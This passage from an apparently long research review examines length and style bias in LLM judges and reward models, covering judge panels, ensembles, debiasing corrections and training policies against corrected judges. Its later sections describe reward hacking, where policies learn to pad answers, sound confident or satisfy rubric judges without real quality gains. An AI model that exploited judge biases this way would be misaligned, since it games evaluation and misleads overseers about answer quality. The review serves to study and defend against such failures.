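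The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide to its behavior. In many failures, the untrained model worked out the right answer, then abandoned it after noticing the cue. On a question about time dilation, it correctly reasoned that moving clocks appear to run slow, then deferred to an "authoritative analysis" that favored the opposite answer.

In a sample of 50 responses from models trained by imitation, 89% included phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% included a check of the answer through calculation or logical steps. After reinforcement learning, 91% included such a check. A judge trained by imitation could likewise write that length should not matter and still choose the padded answer.

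Wang, Zhao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and didn't test length. The improvement from training against misleading claims also carried over to false claims of authority, but not to the order of the options. When the right answer came second, the model kept its original choice 36.4% of the time after training, compared with 38.6% before. Length, like order, is part of how answers appear, not a claim about which one is right, so this training may not reduce verbosity bias either.

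## Does combining several judges cancel the bias?

Combining judges cancels only the biases they don't share. A panel can reduce each judge's bias toward its own answers, because each member favors a different model. A bias toward length is harder to remove this way, since several members may prefer the same long answer.

### A panel of three small judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, replaced GPT-4 as the judge with three cheaper models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged every answer separately. For factual questions, the majority decided whether an answer was right. For open-ended chat, the panel's score was the average of the three models' scores.

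The panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets of simple factual questions, and it cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. On one set, the panel's kappa was 0.76 and GPT-4's was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.73, so part of that gap came from the prompt.

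Verga and colleagues also compared the accuracy scores that each judge gave various chatbots with the scores people gave them. On one test, each chatbot that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. The panel's errors varied least from chatbot to chatbot. On another test, their standard deviation was 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

The panel study didn't measure length bias. Its chat test would be poor at revealing that bias because it compared the panel's ranking of chatbots with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where voters also lean toward longer answers.

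### What averaging does to a preference for length

Suppose judge i's preference for length is a shared part c plus an individual part dᵢ, and the individual parts average zero over all the judges one might pick. The average preference of n judges is then:

average preference = c + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

If the individual parts of the judges' biases are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their average across n judges has standard deviation σ/√n. Using four judges halves the spread and using a hundred cuts it to a tenth, but the shared bias c stays the same size however many judges are averaged.

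The five models in Soumik's test of padded answers scored +0.44, +0.40, +0.24, −0.04 and −0.12, an average of +0.18. A developer who pooled their votes would get a smaller bias than Llama's or either Gemini model's, but larger than GPT-4o's or Claude's.

A majority vote can favor longer answers more than the judges do on average. If the judges never declare a tie, a score of +0.44 means picking the longer answer 72% of the time, and the five judges' rates are 72%, 70%, 62%, 48% and 44%. If they vote independently, the majority picks the longer answer about 67% of the time, which is a score of +0.35. If their votes overlap as much as those rates allow, the panel's verdict always matches that of its middle member, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the panel scores +0.24.

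Combining judges can amplify a bias they share. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters who are each right more than half the time becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. The same arithmetic applies to a shared mistake. If 101 independent judges each pick the padded answer 59% of the time, their majority picks it about 97% of the time. Averaging the judges' scores and choosing the answer with the higher average has a similar effect, because it reduces the noise that sometimes hid the shared preference.

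### How much do judges' errors overlap?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. Kohli then converted the overlap in their errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

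Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

On pairs of answers from RewardBench, a task closer to ordinary judging, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%, but identifying the best member requires the correct labels.

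Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and about 0.44 between models from the same company. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors overlap slightly more.

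In Li, Yu and Li (2026), *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, even 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on tasks of the same kind. The researchers also took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two in each, which made the panels' errors more diverse and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy and their replacements between 15th and 32nd, so a weaker judge with different errors can help a panel more than another strong one.

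Neither study measured length, and the shared errors could have many causes other than a preference for long answers. But these errors do undermine the assumption that the biases of models from different makers will cancel.

Judges trained on the same labels overlap even more. Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of judge on Prometheus's data, and the judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98. If their errors had been unrelated, the correlation would have been about 0.70. Even allowing for noise in the labels, combining the three would add little to using any one of them.

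### Reward models that agree on length

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of scalar reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, using a new seed each time to set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. One kind of ensemble combined five models with different pretraining, and the other combined five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy.

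Eisenstein and colleagues combined the reward models' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last rule lowers an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Bradley-Terry training determines only the difference between two answers' scores, so two reward models can have different zero points, which would make a median or minimum meaningless. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centered near zero.

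The ensembles helped. When the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, the pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. An even larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the ensembles.

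The ensembles didn't remove the preference for length. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer against an ensemble with different pretraining, its summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When they trained a chat assistant this way, about half of its answers were laid out as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Every reward model in the summary ensemble favored longer summaries, and most in the chat ensemble favored lists. Penalizing disagreement can do little about a shared bias, because if all five reward models score a padded answer one point too high, their scores still match.

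The direction of the shared preference seems to depend on the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained models to check whether a summary is supported by its source. Training against these models led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and again all the ensemble members agreed. The two experiments used different source texts, so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference.

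*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when an ensemble's average reward is biased, adding members brings the trained model closer to the one that the biased average favors. Averaging removes the members' independent errors but not the bias they share.

### Can a better formula remove the shared part?

Averaging treats each judge's score as quality plus independent noise. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead models the scores as depending on both quality and other hidden influences that affect several judges at once. It separates the patterns in how the judges' scores vary together into factors, then weights each judge by how strongly its scores reflect the factor treated as quality. The method needs no human labels.

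In scores for a collection of peer reviews, one of the remaining factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. In a set of chat answers compared for safety, the corresponding correlation was only 0.12. These correlations don't prove that length swayed the judges, since a longer review may be more thorough, but length is worth checking as a shared influence.

Zhao and colleagues then tested their method on answers that GPT-4 had edited to add emojis and formatting, or a fake citation, without changing the meaning. The judges scored answers from 1 to 10. The numbers below are how far the combined score moved, up or down, after the edit.

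| Way of combining scores | Emojis and formatting | Fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CARE | 0.38 | 0.23 |

CARE cut the effect of either change by more than a quarter compared with averaging, but most of the effect remained. This test didn't include padding.

The method also relies on an assumption about which factor represents quality. By default, this is the factor that accounts for the most shared variation. If most of the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE would label the length factor as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this error seems possible.

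### Letting the judges talk to each other

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for verbosity bias in two arrangements where models respond to one another's verdicts. In a debate, one model gives a verdict, a critic challenges it, and the first model may revise it. In the other arrangement, a meta-judge reads several models' verdicts and either selects one or writes its own.

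One study lengthened one answer in each pair and measured how often the final verdict stayed the same, so a lower rate means that the added length changed more verdicts. After one round of debate, the rate fell in all nine pairings of judge and critic, on both datasets. For GPT-4o-mini debating a copy of itself, it fell from 71.6% to 63.7% on MT-Bench pairs, and two more rounds didn't restore it. Meta-judges stayed near the level of a single judge. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading four others, the rate was 76.2% on MT-Bench, above its 71.6% alone, but 76.8% on the second dataset, below its 78.9% alone.

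Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but a simpler explanation is that debate makes verdicts less stable. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, and the measure counts any changed verdict, including a change toward the shorter answer. Consistency also fell when the researchers swapped the order of the answers or added a claim about majority opinion. Counting changes toward the longer and shorter answers separately would show how much of the fall came from a preference for length.

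### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cascade uses a cheap judge for most cases and a stronger one for the rest. In CascadedEval, Huang and colleagues let a trained judge decide first and passed the half of its verdicts with the lowest confidence to GPT-4. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the judge's output, averaged over its tokens:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

Here T is the number of tokens in the output and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t. A judge that gives one verdict a 99% chance and the other 1% has an entropy of 0.06 at that step, while a judge split evenly has 0.69. Huang and colleagues then subtracted the entropy of the judge's base model so that confidence reflects what the judge learned in training.

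Averaged over four tests, JudgeLM was right 69.7% of the time alone and 77.5% in the cascade. The cascade came close to GPT-4's 78.9% at half the cost. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3%, so choosing them by confidence added roughly three points. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also accepts confident verdicts and escalates uncertain ones.

A cascade corrects a length bias only if the cheap judge has low confidence when it wrongly prefers the longer answer. In the reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied, high-confidence errors nearly always favored the longer answer, so a cascade would keep those verdicts. Subtracting the base model's entropy might make this worse, because a strong preference for length learned in training would count as confidence. Huang and colleagues didn't test CascadedEval on LLMBar or on padded answers. If the stronger judge is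 less biased, a developer could instead send it every pair in which the cheap judge picks a much longer answer.

### Choosing members that lean in different directions

A panel reduces verbosity bias when some judges favor long answers and others favor short ones by similar amounts, so a developer has to measure each candidate's bias before choosing. In Soumik's test, the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude average +0.03, which is close to neutral, but each score has a margin of error of up to ±0.28. Narrowing that margin to ±0.10 would take about 400 pairs instead of 50.

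The developer also has to measure bias with the prompt the panel will use. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, all five leaned toward the longer answer, and the average for those three rose from +0.03 to +0.21.

| Preference tested | Lowest of the five | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer, simple prompt | −0.12 | +0.44 | +0.18 |
| Longer answer, step-by-step prompt | +0.06 | +0.46 | +0.30 |
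| Markdown, simple prompt | +0.10 | +0.76 | +0.53 |

All five judges are biased in the same direction on markdown, even with the simple prompt. GPT-4o has the weakest bias, so pooling its votes with any other judge's would give a stronger style bias than GPT-4o has alone.

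## Does the correction hold when a model is trained against the judge?

The correction often fails when a model is trained against the judge. Training rewards the policy for any answer the judge overrates, so the policy can learn to produce kinds of answers that the developers' test data never contained. A correction that looks complete on the test data may therefore leave a bias in place, reverse it, or push the policy toward some other fault.

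### A small bias under search

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under that penalty, the best possible policy is:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, R(y) is the judge's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model pads 10% of its answers, and the judge scores a padded answer 0.5 points above an equally good plain one. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of padding by e⁵, or about 148, and the trained model pads 94% of its answers. If a correction removes nine-tenths of the bias, the trained model still pads about 15% of its answers. In a single comparison of two answers, the original half-point bias would change the verdict only when their quality differed by less than half a point.

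### Subtracting length from a finished judge

Retraining a reward model costs money, so several groups correct the scores of one that already exists. Most of their methods are versions of one formula, which Lamparth and colleagues write in general form:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

For question x and answer y, φ is the unwanted feature, such as length, and g is the estimated rise in score per unit of φ. If scores rise by 0.2 per 100 tokens, the correction lowers a 400-token answer's score from 3.0 to 2.2 and a 100-token answer's score from 2.7 to 2.5, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

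The crudest version is a length penalty, where the developer picks g by hand. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a flexible curve of score against length instead of a straight line, and reports that correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Both versions correct for any link between score and length, so they also remove credit that longer answers earned by being better.

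Fein and colleagues make the subtraction inside the model. Just before a reward model produces its score, it holds a list of numbers, h, that represents the answer. They averaged h over wordy correct answers to math problems and over concise ones, and took the direction p from the concise average to the wordy one, scaled to length one. Then they removed that direction from every new answer:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

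Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. If the score is a weighted sum w·h, this lowers the score by (w·p)(p·h). This is the general formula with the model's internal signal of wordiness in place of a word count.

On RewardBench 2, a general test, the correction cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older DeBERTa model. In a Skywork model that had penalized long correct answers, the correlation rose slightly, as desired, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy over five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

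The same technique failed on sycophancy. On questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the reward models favored agreement with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right.

### Corrections that reverse the preference

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) identifies individual neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the question. Its method, CIRM, fixes those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values whenever the model scores an answer.

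They compared it with a length penalty and the curve-fitting method. For the training test, the reward model FsfairX picked the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and Gemma 2 9B learned from those choices by direct preference optimization. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Correction to FsfairX | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | Gemma's answer length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
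|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 1,931 | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 1,611 | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Fitted curve | 59.6 | 80.1 | 1,522 | 51.3% | 60.6% |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 1,923 | 60.5% | 57.8% |

The wrong answer has the richer style on Hard and the plainer style on Easy, so the fitted curve turned a judge that scored elaborate answers higher into one that scored them lower. Shinoda and colleagues say CIRM avoids this trade-off. With FsfairX, though, it did so largely by changing very little. Hard accuracy fell by 0.8 points, and Gemma's answers became eight characters shorter. CIRM had somewhat more effect on GRM, a smaller reward model, raising Hard accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6%.

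Whether the two stronger corrections helped Gemma depends on whether one uses the raw or the adjusted win rate. The raw rate may reward length, and the adjusted rate may not fully correct for it. With GRM as the judge, the length penalty also shortened Llama 3 8B's answers to 1,571 characters, below the 1,968 they averaged before any training. In Gemma's answers, the penalty raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66. This is weak evidence that the policy learned to exaggerate something other than length, since the count comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

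### When the longer answer is the right one

A single value of g treats a request for a child-friendly explanation like a request for one fact. To measure the harm this does, Bu, Huo and colleagues (*Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, 2025) trained reward models on WebGPT's human comparisons and split the pairs by whether the annotators had chosen the longer answer. Balancing, the method Singhal and colleagues used, evens out lengths in the training data. ODIN gives the model separate outputs for quality and length and discards the length output.

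| Reward model | Wrong when people chose the longer answer | Wrong on the other pairs | Overall accuracy | Policy's answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19% | 64% | 62.2% | 261 |
| Balancing | 44% | 37% | 59.1% | 125 |
| ODIN | 45% | 39% | 57.9% | 206 |
| ALBM | 30% | 47% | 63.2% | 228 |

Both earlier corrections, balancing and ODIN, more than doubled the failures on pairs where people wanted the longer answer. Much of that increase is unavoidable, since a judge that favors length seldom fails on those pairs. A judge with no length preference would fail about as often on them as on pairs where people wanted the shorter answer, if both kinds were equally hard. By that standard, the two corrections overshot by only six or seven points.

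Training a policy against the judge made the overshoot matter more. The policy trained against the balanced judge wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred this policy's answers 25% of the time and those of the policy trained against the uncorrected judge 45% of the time. On prompts where people had wanted longer answers, the figures were 20% and 56%.

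ALBM, the method Bu and colleagues propose, keeps the length output and learns from each prompt how much weight to give it. The policy trained with it beat the uncorrected one 37% to 28%. The judge still leans toward long answers, and the paper tests the policy on only one dataset with one GPT-4o judge, so the result is stronger evidence for adjusting for the prompt than for ALBM itself.

### Passing the test and failing in selection

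The correction can fail partly because developers measure the correlation between score and length across all prompts together. If essay prompts draw long answers with high scores and trivia prompts draw short answers with low scores, length and score will correlate even if the judge ignores length within each prompt. Subtracting that correlation then makes the judge prefer the shorter of two equally good essays. The model being trained can't choose its prompts, so only the judge's preference among answers to the same prompt affects it.

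Lamparth and colleagues tested this with 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. Before and after correction, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, a simple form of search called best-of-N selection. A win rate below 50% means that the corrected reward model picked worse answers than the original, after an adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After Fein's method | After the fitted curve | Win rate, Fein's method | Win rate, fitted curve |
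|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | +0.13 | +0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | +0.09 | +0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Across all prompts together, the fitted curve cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, it left all three Skywork models preferring shorter ones. On math problems, it left every model preferring longer answers, and the RM-RB2 model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

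Fein's method did better on most models, but it too made RM-RB2's choices worse. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so the comparison isn't independent. They also did not tune the fitted curve for each model. Most of the win rates are within two percentage points of 50%.

### Shorter answers and more wrong facts

In the paper's main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the scalar models that resisted padding well in JudgeBiasBench. They subtracted a length penalty from its score:

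R′ = R − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They used three strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8), with four random seeds each. Then they tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and states how confident it is.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
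| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended and left MMLU scores unchanged. But the model got many more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence, and its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems. There was no clear change in sycophancy.

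Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, a length penalty discourages hedges and qualifications because they add words, and the judge already rewards a confident tone. There is good evidence for that preference. Fein and colleagues found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole explanation. The model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest penalty. The gap grew mainly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. The experiment also didn't test whether the judge's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty was applied.

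An overly strong penalty could also explain much of the result. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens (training capped them at 256), so there was little excess length to remove. At λ = 4, the policy wrote about as much as the untrained model, and its drop in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. Accuracy clearly fell only at λ = 8, where answers were much shorter than before training, but the size of that drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52.

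Lamparth and colleagues cite some support from an experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which three other, larger policies trained with a similar penalty drifted into over-cautious refusals. That observation was qualitative, with no comparison against an unpenalized policy.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no fixed test set is guaranteed to catch such failures, even one that includes the true quality of every answer.

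The judge in their proof scores an answer by adding its length, a second superficial feature such as confidence, and its true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. These three features are unrelated in the test set. The proof then considers four hypothetical starting models, which differ only in what tends to accompany length in their own answers. Without the reward for length, each model writes less, and whatever accompanied length in its answers declines too.

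| In the starting model's answers, longer ones are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and no more confident | None | Rises | Success |
| Worse, and more confident | Falls | Rises | Success with a side effect |
| Slightly better, and more confident | Falls | Falls slightly | Substitution |
| Better, and no more confident | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

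The judge, the correction and the test set are the same in all four cases, so any test score is also the same. The outcome can't be predicted from these scores because it depends on the starting model.

The paper defines substitution more broadly than the name suggests, as any change in another superficial feature when quality fails to improve. In the proof's example, confidence goes down. If longer answers were less confident, as hedged answers often are, confidence would go up in the same calculation.

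The theorem shows that a test set can mislead, but not that it usually does. The paper cites work by Wen and colleagues in which ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. The proof also requires the test answers to differ from the starting model's own.

A second theorem gives a sufficient test, which is to train or select with the original judge and with the corrected one, then compare the resulting answers on true quality and the other superficial features. Developers can't measure true quality directly, which is why they train judges. A substitute measure can miss the damage, as MMLU did here.

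Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported all this evidence. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the authors' own re-test. Twelve reported better policies but too little about other features, and thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. The survey therefore shows that a few corrections failed and that the evidence for most is incomplete. The standard is also strict, because a correction that improved quality but slightly changed the tone would not count as a clean success.

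### Does this apply to generative judges?

The theorems apply to any judge that gives a numerical score, including one that writes out its reasons first. The corrections are harder to apply that broadly. Fein's method and CIRM need access to the model's internals, and their developers tested them only on scalar models. The fitted curve needs only scores, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports that it also works on GPT-4 as a pairwise judge.

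Policies learn to exploit generative judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. A prompted judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models reviewed the criteria that, according to the judge, each policy had newly satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

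The better judge did not solve the padding problem. Judges with the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct, less relevant and less concise. Lamparth and colleagues note that about 90% of the weight in these lists went to things an answer should include, and that answers meeting more of those criteria tended to be longer. An accurate judge will still reward excess if its instructions give credit for every addition and seldom penalize clutter. The evidence is correlational and comes from single training runs.

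Mahmoud and colleagues did not try a length correction, so their experiment shows that policies exploit generative judges, but not that correcting one bias creates another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants a chosen bias in an LLM judge and studies how the policy comes to exploit it. The same method could test whether correcting one bias creates another, by planting a preference for length and then correcting it.

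*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step of this kind of training, so that a fixed template scores lower. If the judge favors longer answers on every criterion, leaving some criteria out would not remove that preference.

### Recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a judge:

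- Use the corrected judge for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting answers with a method that doesn't share the judge's instructions.
- Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers. A clean result covers only the features on the list.
- Measure the link between score and length within each prompt.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
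- Estimate the correction on more than one dataset, for example one labeled by people and one by a language model.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.
- Report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction.

The spread of the judge's scores matters because the trained policy depends on R/β. If a correction halves every difference between scores, the ranking of answers stays the same, but training proceeds as if β had doubled, and the policy stays closer to its starting point. Its answers may then contain less padding only because it learned less from the judge.
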